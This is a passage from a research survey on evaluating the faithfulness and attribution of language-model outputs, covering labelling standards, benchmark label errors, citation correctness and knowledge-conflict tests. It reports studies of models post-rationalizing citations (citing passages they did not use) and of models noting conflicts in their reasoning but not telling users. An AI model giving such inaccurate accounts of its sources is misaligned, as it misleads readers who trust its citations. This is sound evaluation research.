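Annotators first have to work out what s means in context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the claim to check is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Annotators decide whether they understand the output before they see the source, because the source might fill in what the output leaves unclear. *ContextCheck* (2026) automates part of this with a model that reads each sentence together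 with the ones before it.

The phrase "according to" lets annotators judge a statement against a source that is mistaken, and the guidelines tell them to ignore whether the source is right. But the phrase does not specify how much the hearer knows. A golf fan would affirm that, according to the article, Nicklaus won six Masters, and someone else might not. Ding and colleagues criticise the framework for leaving this open. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' backgrounds affect their judgements, and let users of the framework decide how much knowledge to assume.

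Their annotators nevertheless agreed fairly well, with two annotators giving the same verdict on attribution 88% to 92% of the time across four datasets. But all nine worked in one team and had the same training, so they may have learned a shared convention. When two of the paper's authors labelled 100 examples, they agreed less with the annotators and were generally stricter. Many of the disagreements in question answering were over names, such as whether a document about "mayer" supports a statement about John Mayer.

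One experiment shows that a document can support a model's answer even when the model didn't use it. The model was given a question and the preceding conversation but not the document, and about 15% of its answers were still both understandable and attributable to that document.

### Hard cases

#### Arithmetic

Mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so a document entails the result of any correct calculation from its figures, and that result counts as implicitly supported. Real calculations usually need more than mathematics. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an output that gives the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a checker must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the cinema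 versions. By Ding and colleagues' definitions, the output sentence is out-dependent.

Whether a rounded number is consistent with its source depends on convention. Seo and colleagues found a claim that American men weigh "around 198" pounds on average, checked against a document that gives the figure as 197.9. They call the case ambiguous, though the word "around" surely makes the claim acceptable. A claim of "exactly 198" would contradict the document.

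Judges can also miscalculate. In another of their examples, 5 of 14 vaccinated people and all 6 people on a placebo caught malaria. The difference in infection rates is 1 − 5/14, or 0.643, which matches the claim. GPT-4o counted 13 vaccinated people, got 0.615, and rejected the claim.

#### Dropped hedges

If a source reads "The drug may relieve pain" and the summary reads "The drug relieves pain", the summary claims more than the source. In their instructions to language models, Ding and colleagues allow wording that is weaker or less certain than the document's, but classify anything stronger as fabricated. This fits the definition of entailment, since a certain statement supports a cautious one but not the reverse. The same rule covers an example from Seo and colleagues, in which a council meeting transcript records that a motion carried and the claim is that the council approved it unanimously.

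Entailment is too lenient, though, because it lets a summary weaken the source's claims. If a trial establishes that a drug works and a summary says only that it "might" work, the source entails the summary, but the researchers probably wouldn't accept it as a fair account. Rashkin and colleagues ask annotators whether the source would agree with the interpretation, a test that comes from a journalists' handbook and catches this kind of weakening.

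#### Opinions restated as facts

"The minister says the dam is safe" does not entail "The dam is safe". Ding and colleagues still let a summary state the content of a quotation as fact if its source is clearly identified. They treat such quotations as reliable, by analogy with citations in academic papers. The summary must keep the uncertainty only when the source is anonymous.

One of their own documents shows the problem with this rule. It reports a dispute over a Russian jet. Turkey said the jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", while Russia said it was shot down over Syria. Under the rule, a summary could state as fact that the jet was shot down over Syria, which favors Russia's account in a dispute the article leaves open. The AIS test handles this case better, because a careful hearer would reply that Russia said this and the article only reported it.

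The distinction matters when the source is a rebuttal. An article that debunks a false claim often quotes the person who made it. A reply that repeated the quotation as fact would match a sentence in the article but contradict the article's main point.

#### Misleading omissions

Suppose a one-sentence summary of the pain trial reads, "Pain fell in 80% of the patients who took the drug." The report entails this. But pain also fell in half of the patients on the placebo, and a reader who isn't told so will probably credit the drug with the whole improvement. Ding and colleagues label each sentence separately, so by their method this summary is entirely faithful.

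It would also meet the formal AIS definition. Rashkin and colleagues gave annotators stricter instructions, under which they reject output that lacks important context. Annotators also rate a summary as a whole, because supported pieces can mislead in combination, for example when the summary puts events in the wrong order.

Every summary leaves things out, so omission alone can't be a failure of faithfulness. A workable rule might be to write down what the omission would lead a reader to believe and check that claim like any other. Here the claim would be "The drug relieved pain in 80% of patients who would otherwise have had no relief", and the placebo figures are strong evidence against it. Leaving out the hospital's name wouldn't create a false belief. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to decide what readers would infer, so it still relies on the generic hearer.

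### Wrong and ambiguous labels

These difficulties affect the benchmarks for evaluating judges. Seo and colleagues assembled 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks and had four language models check them against the documents. Where a model disagreed with the human label, three automatic checks screened the model's reasoning. That left 344 claims for the authors to inspect by hand.

They concluded that, of the 344 cases, 117 had wrong labels, 159 were ambiguous, and only 68 were clearly the model's fault. Most of the ambiguity came from incomplete or indirect information in the document (38%) or from vague wording (30%). For instance, a betting company said of an offensive tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant", and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is an apology. Outside knowledge accounted for 20% and numbers for 10%.

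The wrong and ambiguous cases together make up about 16% of the claims. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many unclear claims and balanced the labels. They also inspected only claims on which at least one of the four models disagreed with the annotators, so they would have missed any error that all four models made too.

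A perfect judge would disagree with all 117 wrong labels and, if the labels on the 159 ambiguous claims are effectively random, with about half of those too. Its measured accuracy would be about 89%, so differences of a few points between good judges could easily come from the labels.

Seo and colleagues measured the effect using macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on supported and unsupported claims. The table gives some of their results, with ranks among nine judges in brackets.

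| Judge | Original labels | Labels corrected, ambiguous claims removed | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

Cleaning the data moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth, behind o1 and two other general models it had beaten. The screening method probably explains part of this shift. The ambiguous set contains only claims on which a large language model disagreed with the label, so similar models were bound to score badly on it and to gain from its removal. Seo and colleagues left the four models they used for screening out of the ranking, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The results are good evidence that rankings depend on the labels, but weaker evidence that o1 judges better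 than MiniCheck.

A judge's leniency also varies with its prompt. GPT-4o accepted 91% of the ambiguous claims that depend on outside knowledge when its prompt contained only instructions, but 66% when the prompt also included nine worked examples.

Labels can also be correct by one standard and wrong by the one that the benchmark is meant to apply. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied tests in which a model answers general questions and a program compares its answers with short reference answers R. They contrast two rules for calling an answer a hallucination:

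- Faithfulness to the reference: the answer contains at least one claim c with R ⊭ c.
- Factual correctness: the answer contains at least one claim c that R contradicts, or that is specific and false.

If the reference answer to "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" is "Shakespeare", then "Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford" is a hallucination under a rule that requires the reference to support every detail, but a correct answer under a rule that requires only factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared those labels with automatic ones. Automatic judges that required support from the reference erred mostly by flagging good answers. Rewriting the prompt around factual correctness brought the verdicts closer to the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model. Valjakka and colleagues do not object to requiring support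 from the source for summaries or answers from retrieved passages, since researchers often want to measure that support.

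## Citations that support an answer without having produced it

A citation can be correct even if the cited document played no part in producing the answer. Rashkin and colleagues tested a model without giving it the source document. If the model had looked up the document after answering, it could have cited it correctly for some of its answers.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a faithful citation in a way that excludes such cases. Suppose a system retrieves a set of passages A and writes a statement s with a citation to a passage a. The citation is faithful if

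- a is in A, so the model had the passage in its input,
- a supports s, and
- a causally affected s.

Citation correctness requires only the middle condition. In the main example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin". One retrieved passage gives Berlin as the capital, and another says only that Berlin has the best nightlife.

| How the model arrived at the citation | Cited passage | Correct | Faithful |
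|---|---|---|---|
| It took the answer from the passage on the capital | Capital | yes | yes |
| It answered from memory, then found a passage that agreed | Capital | yes | no |
| It answered from memory, then found a passage containing "Berlin" | Nightlife | no | no |

The reader sees the same answer and citation in the top two rows. In the lower two, the model attaches a citation to an answer that came from its parametric knowledge, which Wallat and colleagues call "post-rationalization."

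They borrow the word "faithful" from interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. Researchers there call an explanation faithful if it is true to the model's own process, and plausible if it merely convinces people. A citation that a model writes along with its answer is an explanation of this kind, as are the reasoning steps a model may write before answering, and models sometimes produce either one after the fact. A citation is therefore faithful if it gives a true account of where a statement came from. A summary could agree completely with an article, and so be faithful to it, even if all the summary's citations were post-rationalized.

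Some systems write the answer and then search for passages that support it. Their citations cannot record where the answer came from, so Wallat and colleagues call them unfaithful by design. Other systems write the answer and the citations together, which makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them.

Citation faithfulness seems to matter mainly to readers who can't or won't check the sources. Wallat and colleagues argue, plausibly, that documents in law and medicine can be too complex to check easily, so readers have to trust that the system used them properly. But someone who opens the passage on the capital will find that it supports the answer, whether or not the model used it, and scholars also often look up a reference for something they already know. For readers who can and do check, the more pressing problem is that many citations are incorrect.

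### How often citations are incorrect

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured citation correctness in conversations about law, research papers and medical guidelines. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions for the model being tested. Every request tells the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

An LLM judge then extracts claims from the responses, searches the web for the cited sources and downloads their full text, including PDFs. It selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text and judges separately whether the reference is real and accurate and whether the source supports the claim. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists, but its questions are supposed to have answers that do not change over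 time.

The table gives the percentage of claims that failed each check when the questions were about research papers.

| Model | Reference failed | Support failed | Either failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 |

Web search removed most of the bad references but left many unsupported claims. The share of claims that cited a real source which did not support them (the last column minus the first) was about 46% for GPT-5.2 with web search and 23% for Opus 4.5. Part of the difference may come from the sources each model chose. Fan and colleagues found that GPT cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedic pages, and that the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved. A model that cites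 a paper after seeing only its web listing can easily get the details wrong.

With web search, the benchmark's overall averages are 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2, but these include the programming questions, where the judge looks for invented packages and functions instead of checking citations. Without those questions, the averages are 30.6% and 45.7%. Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced both models since Fan and colleagues ran these tests, so the figures describe early 2026.

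The judge is accurate enough to show that the problem was large, but not to settle small differences between models. On a little over 120 claims, all from ten responses about research papers, it agreed with human annotators about whether a claim was supported 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The judge could also miss support in parts of a long paper that it did not select.

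None of this tests whether a source influenced an answer. Fan and colleagues argue that an accurate quotation from a source is evidence that the model is drawing on that document. This is fair for a long verbatim quotation, since a model could hardly produce one without having seen the words somewhere. Wallat and colleagues warn against making the same inference from an ordinary claim in the model's own words. When a model answers without web search, it has no supplied passages, so none of its citations can be faithful by their definition.

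### Planting words in the wrong passage

To find post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues relied on a consequence of their definition. If an irrelevant passage enters the input and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. They tested this in four steps:

1. Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved passages, answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and adds citations.
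2. The researchers take a short statement that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The words "Emperor penguin" alone at the end of a passage are not evidence that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin. A model that cites the passage because of them is apparently matching words rather than looking for support.

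| Passage that received the words | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage, added to the other five | 12% |
| A retrieved passage that the model had rated relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues describe their highest figure as "up to 57%" of citations being post-rationalized. That figure is the share of trials in which words planted in a passage drew a citation, in the condition where this happened most often. Passages behind ordinary answers have no planted words, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary citations are post-rationalized.

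The 12% also excludes some of the test items. It is 116 out of 936 cases, although the researchers built 1,344 items with random passages. The old statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers, and 936 is about 70% of 1,344, so they evidently counted only the cases where it reappeared.

Two features of the setup may have raised the rates. Command R+ can cite several passages for one statement, so it may sometimes have kept its original citation and added the altered passage. Cohere's prompt also has the model write the answer first without citations and then again with them, which may encourage it to add citations to an answer it has already produced.

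### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added the control that it lacked. A model might cite an altered passage even without the planted words, so they ran the same input with the words removed and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

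Khan and Bhuyan's prompt requires exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage can gain a citation only if the original passage loses it. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its input.

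They always planted the four consecutive words from the model's own sentence that had the most characters in total. The experiment has three variants, which differ in where they put the words.

| Variant | Where the words go | Citation rate without the words |
|---|---|---|
| Uncited | A retrieved passage that the answer did not cite | 0% |
| Cited elsewhere | A passage that the answer cited for another sentence | 100%, if a citation anywhere in the answer counts |
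| Random | A passage from another question, which replaces an uncited one | 0.2% |

The 0% follows from the design. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the model always picks the most probable next word, so it writes its original answer again. Khan and Bhuyan had chosen the passage because that answer did not cite it. Only the random variant needed new runs, and in those the model cited the foreign passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

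These are the attributable rates for Qwen on four question-answering datasets:

| Dataset | Uncited variant | Random variant |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate at roughly one citation in seven for the three datasets that use Wikipedia. Together the counts come to 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and with only four datasets Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference explains its low rate. A rate from a single dataset can't be treated as a general property of a model.

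#### An artefact of 79% to 90%

In the "cited elsewhere" variant, the raw rates were far higher, from 78.9% on QAMPARI to 89.6% on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan had selected these passages because the original answer already cited them. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, all the passages would have passed the test with nothing planted. The raw rate would then show only that most of them kept a citation they already had, which isn't evidence of post-rationalization.

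Subtracting the control gives negative rates, between −10.4 and −21.1 percentage points. The control is at 100% because of how the researchers picked the passages, so any change to the input could only lower that rate. The negative results therefore don't mean that planting words makes citations less likely.

Counting a citation only when it belongs to the sentence the words came from fixes this. The control rate then falls to almost zero, and the attributable rates are between 10.6% and 19.7%, although only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the planted statement, so their 55% for a similar condition probably does not have this flaw.

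#### Why 57% and 14% differ

On the same dataset, Natural Questions, Wallat and colleagues found 57% for relevant but uncited passages, and Khan and Bhuyan found 14%. Part of the gap comes from counting only answers that repeat the planted words. In Khan and Bhuyan's data, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything, because they were the model's own words. If they reappeared about as often after planting, counting only the answers that repeat them would raise Khan and Bhuyan's figure from 14% to at most about 23%.

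The rest presumably comes from the model, the prompt, the choice of words and the limit of one citation per sentence. Neither study varied these separately. Khan and Bhuyan's rate is easier to interpret, but it comes from a small 2024 model. Neither figure is an estimate for current systems.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to train models to search. In this method, a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a known correct one. This training might also improve citations, since a model that learns to find answers in passages might learn to track which passage it used. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such models, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model.

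The table gives the percentage of citations that moved to the altered passage in the "uncited" variant.

| Dataset | Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the three models was reliably better than Qwen. The only statistically significant difference was a 3-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth, and it was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan used random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer. This is not very surprising, because the reward depends on the answer (and, for R-Search, on some of the search steps), and wrong citations don't reduce it.

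Khan and Bhuyan calculate that their samples gave them an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, and they conclude that the data rule out a large improvement. But 7 points is large relative to these rates. A fall of that size would halve the rate on Natural Questions and was impossible on RAGTruth, where the rate started at 2.9%. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so the training could have prevented a third of these errors without the study detecting it.

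Developers had trained the models to run their own searches over several turns, but Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and asked for a single answer. This kept the evidence equal, but it may also explain why Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for Qwen. The rates therefore describe only the questions that each model answered. The study also included no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

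Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing a model during training whenever a citation follows planted words. This might only teach the model to avoid passages that end in a stray fragment.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their results have another explanation. The words they planted are in the passage, and the prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, so citing the altered passage could be obedience rather than post-rationalization.

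The strength of this objection depends on which words Khan and Bhuyan planted. If a model writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the rule selects "The capital of Germany", which supports nothing without the last two words. If it writes "Berlin is Germany's capital", the rule selects the whole sentence, so the altered passage states the claim and a citation to it is correct. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often the planted words supported the claim.

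The objection is weaker in the Heath Ledger case. The fragment does not name the film or complete the sentence, while the article on Ledger fully supported the answer. The model could cite only one passage, and it cited the worse one. Khan and Bhuyan planted the words only at the very end of a passage, so the fragment's position may have contributed.

Even setting aside the question of support, a citation that moves shows how the model chooses citations, not where it got the answer. In the second run, the model could have read Ledger's name in the article about the actor, recalled it from training or picked it up from the planted fragment. If it read the article and then chose a citation by matching words, it used the evidence but cited it incorrectly. That isn't post-rationalization, because the answer did not come from memory.

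Khan and Bhuyan describe the altered passage as a source the model did not use, because the answer stayed the same. But an unchanged answer does not establish this, since the planted words might have pushed the new answer towards the wording the model would have used anyway.

A citation that stays the same is equally inconclusive. A model could answer everything from memory and then read the passages carefully to find the one that best supports its answer. It would ignore the planted fragments and score close to zero on this test, yet all its citations would be post-rationalized. The test therefore cannot measure the share of citations that are unfaithful, or even bound it. It does show that some models often choose citations by matching words, and such citations are likely to be wrong when two passages share vocabulary.

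A more direct test is to alter the information in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues list such a change as another consequence of their definition, but did not test for it. This test has its own difficulty when the model can already answer without the passage.

### When memory and the passage are each enough

Suppose two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Under a simple test of causation, something is a cause only if the result would have been different without it. By that test, neither stone broke the window. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination.

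The same thing can happen with the capital of Germany. Let m be true if the model's memory alone would lead it to answer "Berlin", and let d be true if the passage alone would. In the simplest case,

the model answers "Berlin" if and only if m or d is true.

If d and m are both true, removing the passage makes d false, but m stays true, so the model still answers "Berlin". The result is the same as for a model that never read the passage.

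Measuring probabilities instead of answers helps only a little, as these invented figures for the probability of the correct answer suggest:

| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer and ignores the passage | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The model knows the answer and reads the passage | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| The model doesn't know the answer and reads the passage | 0.02 | 0.97 |

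An ablation score measures how much removing part of the input changes the output. The score would be 0.95 in the bottom row and 0.01 in the middle row, though the model might have read the passage just as closely in both cases. A small score can therefore mean either that the model ignored the passage or that it did not need it.

The definition's third condition, that the passage causally affected the statement, is hard to apply here. If it means that the statement would have been different without the passage, then a citation is unfaithful whenever the model would have stated the same fact from memory, however closely it read the passage. Models would then give fewer faithful citations as they learned more facts, even if they read passages just as closely. But if any effect on the output probabilities is enough, the condition excludes very little, because almost every passage in the input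 changes them slightly. The passage about nightlife, for example, probably makes "Berlin" a bit more likely.

Wallat and colleagues partly anticipate this. They do not require the answer to change when someone alters the cited passage, as long as the model changes how it arrives at the answer, for instance by relying on its memory. This is sensible, but it means the output alone can't show whether the model used the passage. If someone edits the passage to say that the capital is Hamburg and the model still answers "Berlin", it may have processed the passage and rejected it, or it may never have used it. Wallat and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal states, which could in principle distinguish these cases.

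If the model answers "Hamburg" instead, the passage can determine its answer. The model probably used the original passage too, but it might rely on memory unless the passage contradicts that memory.

Another option is to use only what *IRB* calls "augmentation" questions, which the model gets wrong without the passage. But a model that uses the passage for these questions may still not use it for questions it can answer without it, and those are the questions where its use of the passage is in doubt.

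A model could probably rebut a popular false claim from its training data alone, without the article it cites, so even a correct citation is weak evidence that the model used the article. A better test would be a new false claim whose refutation depends on a finding that appeared after the model's training data ended.

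## Tests that remove or change the evidence

Comparing an output with its source cannot show whether the source shaped it, so researchers also delete some or all of the source, or change the facts in it, and measure the effect on the output.

### Removing the source

The simplest score compares two probabilities for the same finished text y. The model reads y once after the request q and the source c, and once after the request alone:

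score = log P(y | q, c) − log P(y | q)

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given everything before it, so both terms are sums over tokens. Researchers usually divide the result by the number of tokens, because otherwise a sentence could score high just for being long. Here is the calculation for four tokens from a summary of the pain trial, using natural logarithms and invented probabilities.

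| Token | Probability with the trial report | Probability without it | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| % | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| patients | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The average is 3.74 ÷ 4, or about 0.94. Most of it comes from the number, which a model could hardly guess without the report. But the report also makes "patients" more likely because it is about patients, and it would make the same word more likely in the unsupported sentence "The drug also helped patients sleep".

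A high score doesn't show that the model read the source correctly, either. Suppose the summary gave the figure as 48%. The report contains the number 48 (the count of patients who improved), so the model is probably much more likely to make this mistake with the report than without it. The sentence would then score high because the source influenced it, even though it is wrong. A low score is ambiguous too, since the model may be able to produce the sentence from memory, as with the capital of Germany.

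### Finding the sentences that mattered

To find out which part of a long source affected the output, one could remove a single sentence at a time. That takes a separate calculation for every sentence, and it fails when two sentences carry the same information. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations instead:

1. Split the source into sentences and draw random subsets to keep, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying.
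2. For each subset, calculate the probability p that the model assigns to its original response.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this quantity from which sentences remain. The fitting method, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero.
5. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

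In one example, Llama-3-8B wrote about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence source. Removing sentences at random 32 times was enough for a good fit, because two sentences accounted for most of the response.

Random removal also handles repeated evidence better than removing one sentence at a time. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the answer, so the converted probability is H if at least one remains and L if both are removed. Removing only one changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time test would score both at zero. Random removal leaves out the second sentence half the time, and in those cases removing the first lowers the converted probability by H − L. The linear fit therefore gives each sentence a weight of about (H − L)/2. Random removal does not solve the same problem when the model also remembers the fact, because a fact is harder to delete from a model's parameters than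 a sentence is from its input.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution, which identifies what caused a statement, and contrast it with corroborative attribution, which identifies what supports it. If a model misreads a sentence, a search for support may find nothing, but ContextCite can still identify the misread sentence.

### Sensitivity as a detector of unsupported sentences

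If unsupported sentences depend less on the source, a low removal score could help identify them. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) tests this on three benchmarks. RAGTruth contains summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions. TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGBench contains short answers. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

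| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal score alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Removal scores, fluency and length, with a small trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The removal score does worst on short answers, presumably because a model can often produce them from memory. Scoring each sentence separately helps. On RAGTruth, the AUC falls from 0.745 to 0.690 when every sentence is instead given the average score of its answer.

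Bouke emphasises that the removal score needs little computation. With a small model, it uses about one forty-seventh as much as the LLM judge and reaches 0.717 on RAGTruth. But MiniCheck reaches 0.831 with less than twice the removal score's computation, so the removal score's real advantage is that it requires no labelled training data. Adding it to MiniCheck or the LLM judge did not make either more accurate. A good checker, if one is available, is therefore the better way to find out whether the source supports a sentence.

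We can learn even less about evidence use from this result, because none of the six models that calculated the probabilities had written the sentences. Their scores show how much a second model's probabilities depend on the source, and Bouke acknowledges that the model that wrote the text may have used the source differently. A test of evidence use would have to take the probabilities from the model that wrote the text.

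### Changing the facts

If testers edit the source to contradict a fact the model learned in training, an answer that matches the edited version almost certainly came from the source rather than from the model's memory.

Researchers were putting false facts into passages in this way by 2021, and three benchmarks of this kind appeared in 2024. *FaithEval* has 4,992 questions with passages. According to *aiXamine* (2025), the expected response is "unknown" if the passage lacks the answer, "conflict" if passages disagree, and the false answer if the passage contradicts common sense. ConFiQA, from *Context-DPO* (2024), replaces one or more facts in a passage and includes questions that require several steps of reasoning. It labels a response "faithful" if it follows the passage and "stubborn" if it keeps the original fact.

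*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varies the size of the error by multiplying many of the numbers in its documents by factors from 0.1 to 10. Its 1,294 questions cover drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. One document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg, while GPT-4o's answer without the document was 20 mg. GPT-4o followed the document when the figure was the original 30 mg or an altered 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the altered figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg.

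When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's error 61% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. In cases where only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time. Without these cases, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document.

If a document contains an incorrect dose and the model repeats it, ConFiQA and FaithEval count the answer as correct, while ClashEval counts it as wrong. A model's score on any of these benchmarks therefore depends partly on a decision about what models should do.

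### How newer models behave

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) makes this decision explicit by giving models the same conflicts under different instructions. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower if the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way than if the two agreed. (One implausible passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.) When it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. In both tasks, the model sometimes used the source it was supposed to ignore. Conflict made little difference when the task was to copy out a sentence.

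In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used only questions that every model reliably answered correctly without a document, then added a document arguing for a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose falsehoods are the crudest. This fits Bang and colleagues' earlier finding that models given FaithEval's false passages often answer from common sense instead.

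The prompt didn't specify whether to answer from the document, so adopting the document's answer was not clearly a mistake. But only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models mentioned one much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user.

### Do models distort data they don't believe?

A model that doubts its source might also report it less accurately. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this by having models turn data into sentences. They stored local facts about Czechia and Slovakia as triples of subject, relation and object. They then made a counterfactual version by swapping in other entities of the same type, and a fictional version by swapping in invented ones. Nine open-weight models turned 2,847 sets of triples into English,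 Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. The models also had to classify each set as factual, counterfactual or fictional.

An LLM judge, Kimi K3, rated the faithfulness of each output from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the sets that exist in all three versions:

| Input | Mean faithfulness | Difference from factual input |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4.49 | |
| Fictional | 4.46 | −0.030 |
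| Counterfactual | 4.44 | −0.049 |

Both differences are statistically significant but very small. A drop in score from 5 to 1 in about one output in 80 would account for the whole counterfactual penalty.

Even this small penalty may come from the judge. Kochelka and colleagues rated 648 outputs themselves, and Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual input but by only 0.16 for counterfactual input. The difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty, so it is large enough to explain the penalty completely. It can't simply be subtracted from the penalty, though, because they deliberately chose a sample with many poor outputs. With a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the penalty was 0.177. Its scores agreed less well with the human ratings, and a study using only this judge would probably have reported a real effect.

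The penalty was probably small because writing out a triple as a sentence requires hardly any knowledge, much like the copying task on which Sun and colleagues also found little effect. The models may also have failed to detect the false facts, since even the best of them classified only 54% of the inputs correctly, where guessing would give about 33%. But detection seems to have mattered little, because the large models' outputs scored 4.92 for inputs the models classified as counterfactual and 4.94 for those they classified as factual.

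A small average can hide serious errors. When the data gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value exactly.

### Altered text and ordinary text

Changing the facts in a text also makes it unfamiliar, and models may handle unfamiliar text less well even when it doesn't contradict anything they learned in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MemoReason* with 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones but kept the structure, so each question still required the same reasoning.

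All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers to these questions matched the original facts. A drop in accuracy on altered text is therefore weak evidence that memory overrode the source, and researchers need to check whether the wrong answers match the original facts.

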